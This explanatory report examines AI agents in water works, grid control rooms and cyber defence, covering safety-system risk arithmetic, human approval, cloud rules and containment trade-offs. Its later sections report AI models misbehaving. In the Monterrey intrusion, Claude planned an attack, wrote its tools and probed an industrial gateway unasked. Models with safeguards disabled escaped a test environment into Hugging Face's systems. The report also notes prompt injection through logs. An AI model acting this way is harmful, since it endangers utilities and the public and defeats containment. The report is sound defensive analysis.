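CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre wrote the guidance with seven other agencies. The guidance is voluntary. The agencies advise operators, before adding AI to a plant, to check whether an established technology would meet the need.

The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system and the system has no standing connection back into the plant. The works might send a copy of its readings to the office every minute through a one-way gateway, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. If an attacker fooled the office agent with a hostile email, the agent would still have no connection to the pumps. The gateway also keeps the agent on the "recommends" rung of the ladder of autonomy, because an operator has to read its advice and enter the new dose by hand.

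One-way transfer does not protect the data after it leaves. The agencies warn that network diagrams and descriptions of a plant's control logic stay useful to attackers for years. A plant should therefore export the readings the agent needs and keep the diagrams inside.

The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when there is no human in the loop, meaning no person who must approve an action before it takes effect. They don't forbid such control. Where AI changes the control logic itself, they suggest requiring a person to step in at certain points, for example when a second sensor disagrees with the first. K-water's automatic dosing is active control, so the advice to be cautious applies to it even though no language model is involved.

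The plant should also be able to return to ordinary automation or manual operation if the AI fails or its outputs fall outside set thresholds. NIST describes doing this in stages, from full automation to an emergency mode in which operators do more, and then to fully manual operation. The designers have to decide which settings apply when the agent fails. If it fails during the storm and the controller keeps its last target, the plant will keep adding the coagulant dose set for the storm after the river has cleared. Returning to the old formula is safer because it uses current readings.

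Manual operation also requires staff who still have the skills for it. The agencies expect heavy reliance on AI to erode those skills, and they recommend training staff to check the AI's outputs against other instruments and their own senses.

They want logs to record AI decisions under a separate identity from those of ordinary machines and users. Investigators of a contamination incident could then tell whether the operator, the controller or the agent had changed the dose.

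The guidance's firmest statement is that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The agencies' reasons are that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible false information. At the works, deciding whether to cut off the chlorine supply would be a safety decision. An agent that adjusts the chlorine dose throughout the day may never make such a decision, but any of its adjustments could make one necessary.

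### How safety instrumented systems work

A safety instrumented system is separate equipment that brings a plant to a safe state when a limit is crossed, whatever the ordinary controls are doing. It has its own sensors, logic unit, and valves or switches. NIST associates such systems mainly with chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites. Suppose the water works has one on its chlorine line. A second chlorine sensor measures the outgoing water, and if the level is too high, a small dedicated computer closes a valve used only for this purpose.

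Engineers call each occasion on which the system has to act a demand. An accident happens when there is a demand and the protection fails, so for rare demands

*H* = *D* × *P*

where *H* is the number of accidents a year, *D* the number of dangerous demands a year and *P* the probability that the protection fails on demand.

Suppose that existing faults at the works, such as a stuck pump, cause 0.1 demands a year, or one every ten years, and that the protection fails on 0.5% of demands. That gives 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 accidents a year, or one every 2,000 years. The works then installs an agent that makes 500 changes a year, of which one in 1,000 is dangerous. The agent adds 0.5 demands a year, which raises the total to 0.6 and the accident rate to 0.003 a year. The risk is six times higher, even though 99.9% of the agent's changes are safe and the safety system has not changed.

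The table compares this result with some variations, all of them illustrative.

| Case | Demands a year | Accidents a year | Average gap between accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 2,000 years |
| Agent acts alone | 0.6 | 0.003 | 333 years |
| A person stops nine in ten of its dangerous changes | 0.15 | 0.00075 | 1,333 years |
| Agent acts alone, protection fails 0.083% of the time | 0.6 | 0.0005 | 2,000 years |
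| One in ten of its dangerous changes comes with a fault that disables the protection | 0.6 | 0.053 | 19 years |

The figure for human approval comes from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE assumes that an operator typically fails to take the right action one time in ten, or one in a hundred with exceptional care in design and training. Those rates are for operators responding to a problem such as an alarm. An operator who approves 500 sensible-looking proposals a year may well miss more than one in ten dangerous changes.

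Better protection can also offset the agent's demands. A paper from NTNU and SINTEF, a Norwegian university and research institute, shows that as demands rise, protection must become more reliable to keep the accident rate the same. Here the failure probability would have to fall from 0.5% to about 0.083%. International standards grade protection by safety integrity level (SIL), and the works would have to move from SIL 2 (failure probabilities from 0.1% to 1%) to SIL 3 (0.01% to 0.1%). That might mean spending the money the agent saved on chemicals on a new safety system.

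Testing the existing system more often is cheaper. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains that hidden faults accumulate between tests, so the chance of failure grows until a test reveals the faults and someone repairs them. For a simple system, the average probability of failure is about half the yearly rate of hidden faults multiplied by the years between tests. Testing every two months instead of every year would cut the probability to a sixth, which is enough in this example. However, the standards for SIL 3 also restrict the equipment's design, and some tests require stopping the process.

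### When demands become frequent

The multiplication predicts far too many accidents if the agent makes changes much more often. Suppose it adjusts the dose about every ten minutes, or 50,000 times a year, and one change in 1,000 is still dangerous. The protection would face about 50 demands a year, and the formula would predict an accident every four years. But a protection system that is tested yearly and fails 0.5% of the time develops a hidden fault only about once in 100 years, and accidents can't happen more often than the protection fails.

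King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, gives a formula for a simple system that works in both situations:

*H* = *λ* × (1 − e^(−*DT*/2))

Here *λ* is the yearly rate of hidden faults and *T* is the number of years between tests. At 0.6 demands a year the result is 0.0026, close to the 0.003 from simple multiplication. At 50 demands a year it is 0.01, the same as *λ*, because a demand nearly always comes before the next test, so nearly every hidden fault leads to an accident.

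The works would have an accident about once a century, 20 times its original rate. It would also be using its emergency protection as part of everyday control. Standards treat more than one demand a year as a separate "high demand" case, and King found that engineers often fail to recognise it. A works that gives an agent frequent control could make the same mistake, because its existing safety calculation was probably done when demands were rare.

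British practice also limits how reliable an assessor can assume the agent to be. For a control system that has not met safety standards, HSE accepts a claimed rate no lower than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 0.09 a year. An assessor who treated the agent as a separate system of this kind would add at least 0.09 demands a year, however well it had done in tests, nearly doubling the 0.1 in the example.

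### Shared sensors and networks

All these calculations depend on the agent and the protection failing independently. Suppose the works saves money by using one chlorine sensor for both, and dirt makes the sensor read low. The agent responds to the low reading by raising the dose, and the safety system, which receives the same reading, leaves the valve open. One fault has created the demand and disabled the protection, so the probability of failure in that case is close to 100%.

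Even a small share of such cases causes most of the accidents. In the table's last row, one in ten of the agent's dangerous changes comes with a shared fault. Those changes alone cause 0.05 accidents a year, 100 times the original rate. All other causes together add less than 0.003.

An agent on the same network as the safety system, or an intruder who controls the agent, could also change the limit at which the safety system acts. Some modern products combine control and safety functions, which NIST notes makes it easier to pass information from the safety system to the ordinary controls. The works can keep that benefit by letting the safety system send out its status but accept no commands from the agent's side.

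HSE tells operators to consider other links that are easier to overlook, such as shared power supplies, cable routes, maintenance procedures and staff. If one technician calibrates both chlorine sensors with the same faulty test solution, both sensors will have the same error. The works can reduce this risk by buying sensors of different types and having different people maintain them.

The software that checks an agent's proposals can also miss the same errors as the agent. In Alhazmi's design, the language model uses a simulation before it proposes a change, and the checking software uses the same simulation to decide whether to block the change. The simulation represents the plant under normal assumptions and has no information about the true cause of a disturbance. It can therefore predict that a change is safe when the change later contributes to a shutdown, and neither the model nor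 the checker will catch the error.

### Why office remedies do not carry over

Many safeguards for an agent in a benefits office work because a claim can wait. An official can leave a doubtful case in a queue until Monday and pay the claimant in the meantime. But if a tank at a water works is 20 minutes from overflowing, it could overflow while the agent waits for an approver who is away from the screen.

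Undoing a command does not undo its physical effects. If an agent closes a valve too quickly, the pressure surge can burst a water main, and reopening the valve will not repair the main.

Routine security measures can also be dangerous in a plant. Locking an account after several wrong passwords is sensible in an office, but it could shut out a plant operator during an emergency. Restarting a computer may interrupt a process that has to run continuously. NIST notes that operators often have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead, and that both the manufacturer and the plant should test an update thoroughly before it is installed. If researchers found a serious flaw in the agent's connection to the controllers, the plant might have to disconnect the agent and run without it until the next planned shutdown.

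These problems are worse with older equipment, and industrial equipment often lasts 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, compared with three to five years for office computers. Older controllers may lack passwords, encryption and error logs, and may not have enough memory to add them. Such a controller can't record that a command came from an agent, so the plant would need a newer computer in front of it to identify and log each command. Some manufacturers also withdraw support if a customer installs another company's software without their agreement.

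Suppliers replace language models far more often than plant owners replace controllers. A controller installed today could outlast a dozen versions of the agent's model, and the owner would have to test each new version as a change to the plant. The owner should therefore insist on a contract that lets it decide when to upgrade, although no contract can guarantee that the supplier will keep an old version available for 15 years.

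### The case for more autonomy

Human operators are not always a safe alternative. Shin reports that operators took more than 30 minutes to respond to sudden changes in water quality, because they tested the water in a laboratory, consulted a reference table and set the dose by hand. In a storm, the plant could send out badly treated water during that time. Shin also cites the falling population of South Korea's regions as a reason to automate, since small towns may struggle to find skilled operators.

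Electricity grid operators used to balance supply and demand mainly by instructing large power stations. A grid with millions of solar panels, batteries and car chargers has too many parts for people to direct individually, and the panels' output changes whenever a cloud passes.

These are good arguments for automation, but they do not show that a language model should provide it. K-water uses predictive models, and grids have long used ordinary control software. The case for language models is stronger in unusual situations that such software was not designed for. Alhazmi, who works for the chemical company SABIC, argues that automation leaves these situations to human operators, whose mistakes in them are a leading contributor to industrial accidents. Shutting a plant down at the first sign of trouble doesn't fully solve this problem, because accidents are concentrated in shutdowns and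 restarts.

An agent that handles such situations well would prevent some demands on the safety system, but it would also cause some. In Alhazmi's simulations, the main model prevented all 15 shutdowns that basic controls allowed, but so did conventional software. The models tested intervened in 42 of 60 runs that needed no action, and one of those interventions led to a shutdown.

The works would first need evidence that its agent prevents more demands than it causes. In the example, existing faults cause 0.1 demands a year, so even an agent that prevented all of them would have to cause fewer than 0.1 a year to make the works safer. At 500 changes a year, that means fewer than one dangerous change in 5,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 consecutive changes without a dangerous one, or 30 years at a single works.

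K-water has 43 plants. If each ran the same agent and made 500 changes a year, together they would reach 15,000 in just over eight months. The combined record would be useful evidence only if the plants were alike, the model stayed the same throughout and the period included enough storms. A record of 15,000 changes in calm weather would show little about how the agent performs in storms, when it could do the most harm. The agent could build some of the record sooner and without risk by proposing changes for operators to compare with their own decisions.

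The works would also have to show that its protection shares no sensor or network with the agent, and that its staff can run the plant without the agent. The second condition is hardest to meet where skilled operators are scarce, which is also where the case for autonomy is strongest. If a region has only one skilled operator for three works, that person can take over one of them when its agent fails. But if all three agents use the same model, a bad update or a supplier's outage could stop them all at once. The region would then need ordinary automation that can keep at least two of the works safe until more people arrive.

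## Trials in grid control rooms and tests on simulated plants

Grid operators already use AI agents built on language models, but mainly to read and advise. A grid operator's mistake can black out everyone connected to the network, and households can't switch to a different grid.

### Outage reviews in California

Owners of power stations and transmission lines must ask the grid operator before taking them out of service for repairs. The operator checks that the rest of the network could cope, even if something else failed on the same day. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) does this for much of the western United States. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026) reports that CAISO receives more than 500 new requests a day for power stations and 200 for transmission lines. Analysts spend about 40 hours in total reviewing them, or roughly three and a half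 minutes per request.

CAISO now uses agents from the software company OATI for part of this work. One agent checks the next day's requests overnight, compares them with past outages and flags anything unusual. It can process more than 500 requests in under eight minutes. Another answers questions about operating procedures and cites the documents it used, and a third monitors critical outages and alerts staff when conditions change. Khuhro describes some of the agents as autonomous, but only in the sense that an event can start them without a request from a person. Human reviewers make the decisions.

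The agents run in OATI's own data centres. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a September 2025 report from Idaho National Laboratory by Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, still described the project as a pilot, so it reached daily use within a year of that report.

Khuhro, a senior vice president at OATI, gives figures for speed but none for accuracy. The most useful figure would be how often the agents miss a dangerous conflict, such as two requests that would together cut off a city's main supply. If three of 500 requests contained such a conflict and the agent found two of them, it would have judged 99.8% of the requests correctly but missed a third of the dangerous ones. When an audience asked how to test for missed events, Khuhro and the other speakers recommended comparing the AI with conventional methods, checking each use and area separately, and keeping people involved. This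 advice is sensible, but another grid operator couldn't use it to judge how well the agents work.

### Assistants for alarm floods

One fault on a grid can set off hundreds of alarms, because every piece of equipment it affects reports a problem. The National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory, is developing eGridGPT to help operators interpret these alarms. eGridGPT, which includes an alarm tool called SEA-IT, combines a language model with a digital twin, a simulation that engineers keep matched to the real grid.

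In an example in Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, an operator asks SEA-IT to check the alarms and run simulations. The tool reports that measurements have stopped arriving from many substations and requests approval to restart the data link, then to recalculate the flows on the grid, and finally to change the output of power stations. The operator answers yes or no each time. The first two steps affect only data and calculations, but the third would change the physical grid, and an operator used to pressing "yes" could approve it too quickly.

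SEA-IT runs on local hardware, according to Choi's *Control Room of the Future* (2026). Choi also lists problems the laboratory has yet to overcome, including extreme events that were absent from the AI's training and confidentiality agreements that keep grid data from developers.

EPRI, a research institute that works with electricity companies, has an assistant called aLLarMa. Operators can ask it in plain English which alarms are active, how they relate to one another and which ones keep switching on and off. EPRI (2026) describes the online version, a demonstration covering a single substation, as early-stage. EPRI added basic suggested actions this year.

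EPRI keeps the grid data separate from aLLarMa's language model and states that its safeguards "eliminate hallucinations", but gives no test results. The separation should at least keep made-up alarms out of the results table, though it can't guarantee that the search matches the operator's question. If she asks for voltage alarms since midnight and the software searches from noon, the table will list real alarms but may omit the one she needs.

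| Tool | Task | What it can change | Where it runs | Published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OATI's agents at CAISO | Check outage requests, find procedures, watch for problems | Nothing on the grid | OATI's data centres | None |
| eGridGPT and SEA-IT | Explain alarms, run simulations, suggest responses | In the example, power station output if the operator agrees | Local hardware | None |
| aLLarMa | Search and explain alarms, suggest basic actions | Nothing on the grid | Local hardware or a private cloud | None |

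EPRI also has a tool called Raphson, whose agents carry out planning studies. An engineer approves the scope of a study, and the agents set up the simulations, fix simple errors in them and write the report. One agent works on the settings of protective relays, the devices that disconnect a faulty line. The agent is not connected to the live grid, but if engineers copied a wrong setting from its report, a relay could disconnect a healthy line months later.

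### Propose, simulate, decide

In many of these projects, a language model proposes an action, a conventional physics simulation tests it, and an operator decides whether to take it. *A Roadmap Towards Agentic Intelligence in Power Systems* (Xie, 2025) takes this approach in PowerAgent, whose agents call simulation programs that engineers already trust. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory also takes this approach, with agents that look for overloaded lines and abnormal voltages, identify other paths for the power, check what the generators can do, and test the recommended action before showing it to anyone.

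In a hypothetical grid, a line with a safe limit of 100 megawatts (MW) is carrying 110. The agent proposes to reduce output at power station A and raise it by the same amount at station B, on the other side of the bottleneck. Electricity spreads over every available path, so each megawatt moved relieves this line by only a fraction of a megawatt. The new flow is

*F* = *F*₀ − *s* × *M*

where *F*₀ is the present flow, *M* the number of megawatts moved and *s* the fraction. If *s* is 0.4 and the agent moves 30 MW, the flow falls to 110 − 0.4 × 30 = 98 MW, which is within the limit.

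A full simulation does this for every line and checks the voltages. It then repeats the calculation with each major line or generator removed in turn, because the grid should survive the loss of any one of them. This catches a large class of language-model errors, such as a proposal that fixes one line by overloading another, but not errors in the simulation's input data.

One such error is a wrong model of the network. If the model includes a line that is out for repair, the true value of *s* might be 0.3 instead of 0.4. Another error is an outdated measurement. If the reading is five minutes old, the line may now be carrying 114 MW. The table shows the real flow in each case.

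| What is wrong | Flow after moving 30 MW | Flow after moving 50 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98 MW | 90 MW |
| The network model | 101 MW | 95 MW |
| The measurement | 102 MW | 94 MW |
| Both | 105 MW | 99 MW |

The simulation predicts 98 MW for the smaller move in every row, and the operator will probably agree, because her screens use the same network model and readings. Moving 50 MW leaves a margin of 10%, which is enough here even when the simulation and the operator are both wrong. That margin is reasonable, since Stewart and colleagues put the combined inaccuracies of grid simulations at around 10%. But if station B costs $20 more per megawatt-hour than station A, the larger move costs $1,000 an hour instead of $600.

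The operator can also test the network model by moving 10 MW first. The simulation predicts that the flow will fall by 4 MW, so a fall of only 3 MW would mean the model is wrong. Ordinary software can guard against stale data by rejecting any reading above a certain age.

No margin helps when the agent correctly pursues the wrong goal. Suppose a storm has damaged a line in dry hills, and the agent, told to restore supply as fast as possible, proposes switching the line back on. The simulation passes the proposal because flows and voltages would stay within limits, but it does not model the risk of fire. Californian utilities sometimes cut off whole districts in high winds because a spark could start a wildfire. An operator who has seen the weather forecast might refuse the proposal, but it would be safer for engineers to make fire risk a separate limit that the software checks every time.

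### What success in a simulation is worth

In the simulated chemical plant described earlier, Alhazmi's main language model prevented all 15 shutdowns, as did conventional software. But with only 15 runs, the model's true failure rate could be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. The evidence of needless interventions is stronger, because they occurred in 70% of a larger set of runs.

Xie warns that agents tend to make mistakes when they carry out a complex task from start to finish. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a ten-step task without an error only about 82% of the time. A simulator can help by checking steps such as a change in generation, but it cannot check the choice of which problem to work on.

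A high overall score may also hide the errors that matter. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation for the regional reliability body Texas RE, Dziho (2026) trained a small model to predict which points on a local network were at risk of bad voltages. It classified 38 of 45 points correctly (84%) but missed five of the 21 that were at risk. The model was a classroom example, not an agent, and it had data for only one moment on the grid. Dziho determined the correct answers with an ordinary power-flow calculation, so an operator with time to run that calculation would have no reason to use the AI.

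Simulations often leave out the worst days on a grid. Kroposki gives 57 gigawatts as the typical winter peak demand in Texas and 67 as the extreme. In the cold of February 2021, the peak reached 69. An agent tested only on winters up to the 67-gigawatt extreme would not have been tested at that level, which came in a week when operators most needed help. Stewart and colleagues make the general point that simulated data is cleaner than real data and often leaves out unusual cases.

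Success in a simulation is a good reason to let an agent advise on a live grid, but not to let it control one. Failure is stronger evidence of how an agent would perform there, because one that can't handle clean data and familiar faults is unlikely to do better in a real storm.

Some of the best reports from live grids concern narrower systems that are not language models. Entergy Louisiana uses AI on smart-meter data to predict which transformers are about to fail, and the system can reroute power automatically. Stewart and colleagues report that it has prevented 536 outages. That figure is an estimate of outages that would otherwise have happened, and it would be more informative if compared with the record of a similar district without the system.

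### Ranking uses by consequence

The Idaho report gives utilities a method for deciding where to be most careful. For each use of AI, they consider ten kinds of attack, such as false sensor data or tampering with the model. They judge how bad the result could be on nine criteria, including the size and length of a power cut, danger to people, damage to equipment and loss of private data. The authors also rated what could happen if a utility did without AI. The table combines the two sets of ratings where both exist.

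| Use | Consequence if the AI goes wrong | Consequence of not using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting equipment failures | Lowest | Low |
| Finding faults | Moderate to high | High |
| Controlling the grid automatically | Highest | Moderate |

AI is most justified for finding faults, because slow manual work prolongs power cuts and a crew can confirm the location before it digs. It is least justified for automatic control, where the danger is greatest and going without AI has only moderate consequences. Today's control rooms mostly use agents appropriately, to review requests and explain alarms rather than control equipment.

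Four authors assigned these ratings using their own judgement, and they say that a use they rank as moderate could be high-risk in another utility. The ratings also measure how bad an event would be, not how likely it is. Some uses that look harmless can become serious in an emergency. Stewart and colleagues suggest that AI could send customers messages about power cuts without human approval, but they also note that large exercises simulating attacks on the grid routinely include false messages, because these can spread panic.

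To apply the method, a utility also needs to know what happens when the AI is unavailable, wrong or slow. Engineers can probably locate faults by hand if the tool for that job stops working, but customers may wait much longer for power if the system that manages outages stops. A delay of a few seconds makes no difference to a planning study but could make a tool useless for cutting off a fallen line before it starts a fire.

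Stewart and colleagues would let AI act alone only after a trial in which it advises and people decide. It might have to give correct recommendations 99% of the time, for example. In CAISO's overnight review of 500 requests, that would mean about five wrong assessments every night. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious those errors are, so a utility should set a separate, stricter standard for dangerous ones.

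### North American rules on AI and the cloud

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, and in the United States the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. A separate group of standards, called Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP), covers security. None of NERC's standards is specifically about AI, nor are any of those that ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP September 2026 Update Letter* (2026) lists as due to take effect up to October 2029. NERC is drafting rules for data centres and similar loads, but those concern AI as a consumer of electricity.

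The existing rules still apply to the computers that run AI. A utility that installs an alarm assistant on a protected system has to control who can use it and manage changes to its software. But the utility could meet all these rules with an assistant that misses a third of dangerous faults, because no standard limits the error rate. Dziho advises utilities to fit AI into the existing rules and have people review its recommendations. That is workable for security, but Stewart and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to test whether AI is safe to use on a grid.

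Restrictions on cloud services are a bigger practical obstacle. Kroposki tells utilities that the CIP standards currently allow no cloud service. Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud* explains more precisely that no requirement forbids cloud use, but larger operators effectively cannot use the cloud for some activities. This is because the standards protect individual devices, and a utility has to identify each one and prove that it is secure. A cloud provider may run the same software on many machines that the utility never sees.

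The restriction depends on how much generating capacity a company controls, with stricter requirements beginning at 1,500 MW. *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services* (Folkerth, 2026) reports that some smaller companies already run control centres for their power stations in the cloud. A company that controls 1,400 MW of solar farms this way could therefore buy one more large farm and become subject to rules that its control centre cannot meet.

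Utilities have more freedom to store confidential grid information in the cloud. Since January 2024, the standards have allowed them to protect it with methods such as encryption. Encryption is less helpful for AI because a language model ordinarily has to process text in unencrypted form. A utility that sent a network diagram to a cloud model would need other ways to control who could see it.

NERC is working on a second set of security standards, the "100 series", which would let utilities use cloud services with suitable controls. The standards would state what a utility must achieve and let it choose how. Utilities could keep following the old rules for systems with no cloud component. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) warns that a utility that uses the cloud may depend on its provider for evidence of its own compliance, so it would need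 a contract that obliges the provider to keep and share records.

By August 2026 NERC had published drafts of some of these standards for informal comment but adopted none, according to HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026). NERC aims to finish the standards by the end of 2027, and FERC would then have to approve them. This process can take more than a decade. NERC began work in 2016 on rules for virtualization (running several separate software computers on one physical machine). FERC approved those rules in March 2026 in *Order No. 919; Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), and they become mandatory in July 2028.

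For now, a utility that wants a language model close to its protected systems has a strong reason to run an open-weight model on its own hardware. This keeps grid data on site, but the best open-weight models are some months behind the leading commercial ones. The utility would also have to test for itself how well its model resists hidden instructions, since the small open-weight models described earlier did this badly.

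## Responding to cyberattacks and outages

Agents in grid control rooms mostly give advice, because the operator usually has time to weigh it. During a cyberattack, the operator may have only minutes, so there is more pressure to let agents act alone. An online shop that suspects an intruder can close its website for the evening and lose some sales, but a water utility has to keep supplying water while its staff look for the intruder. A hasty defence could cut off the same households the attack threatened.

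### Why operators want faster responses

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in July 2026 that attackers using AI could already study a target and find its weaknesses in minutes instead of weeks (The Record, *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*). In November it reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses with common tools, but they worked faster, more persistently and at lower cost (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Some of the attacks took services offline.

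Suppose an intruder needs 40 minutes to get from an employee's laptop to the computer that links a water utility's offices to its plant. If the alert waits an hour in a queue, even an analyst with good judgement will see it too late. An AI agent could disconnect the laptop within seconds.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. However, the institute had disabled the models' safeguards, no defenders were active, and a setup error gave the models extra access.

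Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports an argument by Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, that defenders can't simply copy attackers' methods. An attacker's software gets a clear signal when it succeeds, and a failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm. A defender's software often gets no such signal, and it works on live systems, where a wrong move can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. Chismon therefore thinks that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it, and that organisations cannot yet rely on agents for defence. The NCSC is nevertheless developing defensive agents for government networks and critical infrastructure in a programme called Cyber Shield.

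### The Monterrey intrusion

In January 2026 an unknown attacker broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area in Mexico. The intrusion was part of a campaign against several Mexican government bodies. The security company Gambit Security later recovered a large collection of the attacker's files and asked Dragos, which specialises in protecting industrial systems, to help analyse the attack on the utility.

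Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that the files showed the attacker using commercial AI models. Anthropic's Claude planned much of the intrusion and wrote the software for it, and OpenAI's GPT models processed the information the attacker collected. When the attacker asked Claude to survey the office network, it found a server that connected the offices to the plant's monitoring and control systems. Claude identified this server as an important target, although the attacker had not asked it to look for industrial equipment and had shown no real knowledge of it.

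Claude then tried to get into the gateway, but every attempt failed. The attacker moved on to stealing data, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*, and Dragos found no evidence that anyone had reached the control systems.

Dragos warns against exaggerating the case. The models contributed no new way of attacking industrial equipment, and when Dragos published its findings in May 2026, it had not seen AI attack infrastructure by itself. Dragos sells the kind of network monitoring it recommends in response, but its finding about speed does not depend on that recommendation. An attacker with no industrial expertise had a promising route towards the plant within hours of breaching the office network. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), from the water industry's security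 information centre, concludes that utilities have less time between an office breach and a possible effect on operations.

Utilities can no longer reasonably rely on an intruder in the office network overlooking the plant or failing to understand it. A one-way gateway like the one described earlier protects the plant even if the intruder knows exactly what is on the other side.

### From detection to restoration

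The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* advises organisations to let AI act alone only when the action is narrow, reversible and approved in advance, and to have a person approve anything with a large effect. The table applies this advice to a hypothetical attack on the water works described earlier. The attack begins when an office laptop starts contacting dozens of servers at two in the morning.

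| Step | What the agent may do alone | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Read logs and group related alerts | Which kinds of alert to ignore in future |
| Judge | Set out the evidence and likely causes | Whether to treat the event as an attack |
| Contain | Disconnect an ordinary office laptop | Whether to disconnect servers or plant equipment |
| Repair | Test a patch on a copy of the system | Whether to install it on the live system |
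| Restore | Compare the rebuilt system with a known good version | Whether to overwrite data or reconnect to the plant |

Agents are well suited to detection because they can read logs all night without changing anything. But an intruder may be able to get text into those logs, so agents need protection against prompt injection here too.

Judging the event is harder, because an intruder may have compromised the laptop, or it may be running a new backup program that the security team wasn't told about. An agent can gather the evidence faster than an analyst, but it may also invent a convincing explanation. The Directorate therefore tells staff to check the agent's account against the evidence, and warns that people get tired of checking.

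A few seconds can matter most during containment, which the next two parts of this section cover. Repair and restoration usually allow more time. If the works restores Sunday's backup on Wednesday, it may erase three days of water-quality readings, so the Directorate asks for human approval before an agent restores a system or rolls back data. Deleting malicious software can also destroy evidence of how the intruder got in.

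Agents are useful when several attacks happen at the same time. A small utility may have only two analysts, who can't investigate ten laptops at once, but an agent can follow a prepared plan for each one. The utility should also rehearse responding to the same attacks without the agent, because an attacker may disable it first.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued further advice on 24 July, after OpenAI models with their safeguards turned off left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The Directorate still expects agents to make defenders much more effective. As in its earlier guidance, it favours low-risk tasks and narrow access, and it advises organisations to give agents more autonomy only as evidence of safety accumulates. Staff should be able to follow what an agent is doing, reverse its actions and stop it partway through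 a task. These controls matter more for defensive agents than for most others, because a defensive agent can often disconnect computers and change security settings across a whole network. An intruder who controlled the agent could use it to attack many computers at once.

### A laptop and a pump controller

Chismon's post lists five factors to consider when deciding whether to automate a defensive action: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The table uses them to compare two disconnections at the water works.

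| Consideration | Office laptop | Pump controller |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | One employee | Every household the pump supplies |
| Impact | Lost working time | Low pressure or an overflowing tank |
| Criticality | A spare laptop can replace it | The town may depend on it |
| Predictability | Much the same effect every time | Depends on tank level and demand |
| Reversibility | Reconnect it | Reconnecting it does not bring back lost water |

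A pump controller that is disconnected from the network keeps running the pump to its last set point. Suppose a tank overflows at four metres, and an intruder has raised the set point from three metres to five. An AI agent detects the intruder and disconnects the controller. The operator can no longer correct the set point from her screen, so the pump keeps filling the tank. If the water is at three metres and rises a metre an hour, the tank overflows in an hour, half an hour before an engineer who lives 90 minutes away can arrive.

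In this case the agent was right about the attack, but its response made the damage harder to prevent. If it had been wrong, the operator would have lost control of a healthy pump.

A safer automatic response is to cut the connection between the offices and the plant while keeping the operator's connection to the controllers. The offices would lose their live readings, but the operator could still correct the set point. The works has to test this in advance, because an old dependency, such as a plant login that relies on an office server, could lock the operator out.

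Even this response is too narrow if managers don't trust the separation between the business network and the control systems. In May 2021 criminals locked computers in the business network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States. The company had no evidence that they had reached the pipeline's controls, but it shut the pipeline down for several days as a precaution, and many filling stations ran out of fuel. People made that decision without AI, but an agent with the same authority could have made it in seconds, before anyone had asked how much fuel was in storage.

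Attackers could also exploit automatic disconnection. Someone who cannot reach the pump could fake the signs of an attack on it so that the agent disconnects it. The more reliably the agent responds to those signs, the more likely this is to work.

### One real attack in 10,000 alerts

Most security alerts have harmless causes. Suppose a network produces 10,000 alerts, one of which comes from a real attack, and an agent disconnects a device each time it classifies an alert as an attack. The agent detects 99% of attacks and mistakes 1% of harmless alerts for attacks.

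On average, the agent makes 1 × 0.99 = 0.99 correct disconnections and 9,999 × 0.01 = 99.99 wrong ones. The share that are correct is

0.99 / (0.99 + 99.99) ≈ 0.0098

or about 1%. An agent that its supplier could fairly advertise as 99% accurate is wrong about 99 times out of 100 when it acts. The cause is the rarity of attacks, so a better detection rate hardly helps, as the table shows.

| Agent | Correct disconnections | Wrong disconnections | Share correct |
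|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.99 | 100 | 1% |
| Detects every attack | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Wrong about 0.1% of harmless alerts | 0.99 | 10 | 9% |
| Wrong about 0.01% of harmless alerts | 0.99 | 1 | 50% |

Adding a second check can reduce false alarms as much as using a much better agent. If the second check also wrongly flags 1% of harmless alerts, and its mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, only about one of the 100 false alarms will pass both. But two programs that read the same log seldom make unrelated mistakes. Calling the laptop's owner is a better second check, although it takes longer at night.

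Disconnecting devices automatically can still be worthwhile when only about 1% of disconnections are correct. With about 101 wrong disconnections for each correct one, the harm prevented in a real attack must be more than 101 times the cost of a false alarm. If disconnecting a laptop wastes $30 of an employee's time, the response has to prevent more than about $3,000 of damage, and many attacks cause more than that. If disconnecting a pump controller costs $50,000 in emergency work and lost water, the response has to prevent more than $5 million of damage. It would often prevent much less, since the intruder's settings may remain in place.

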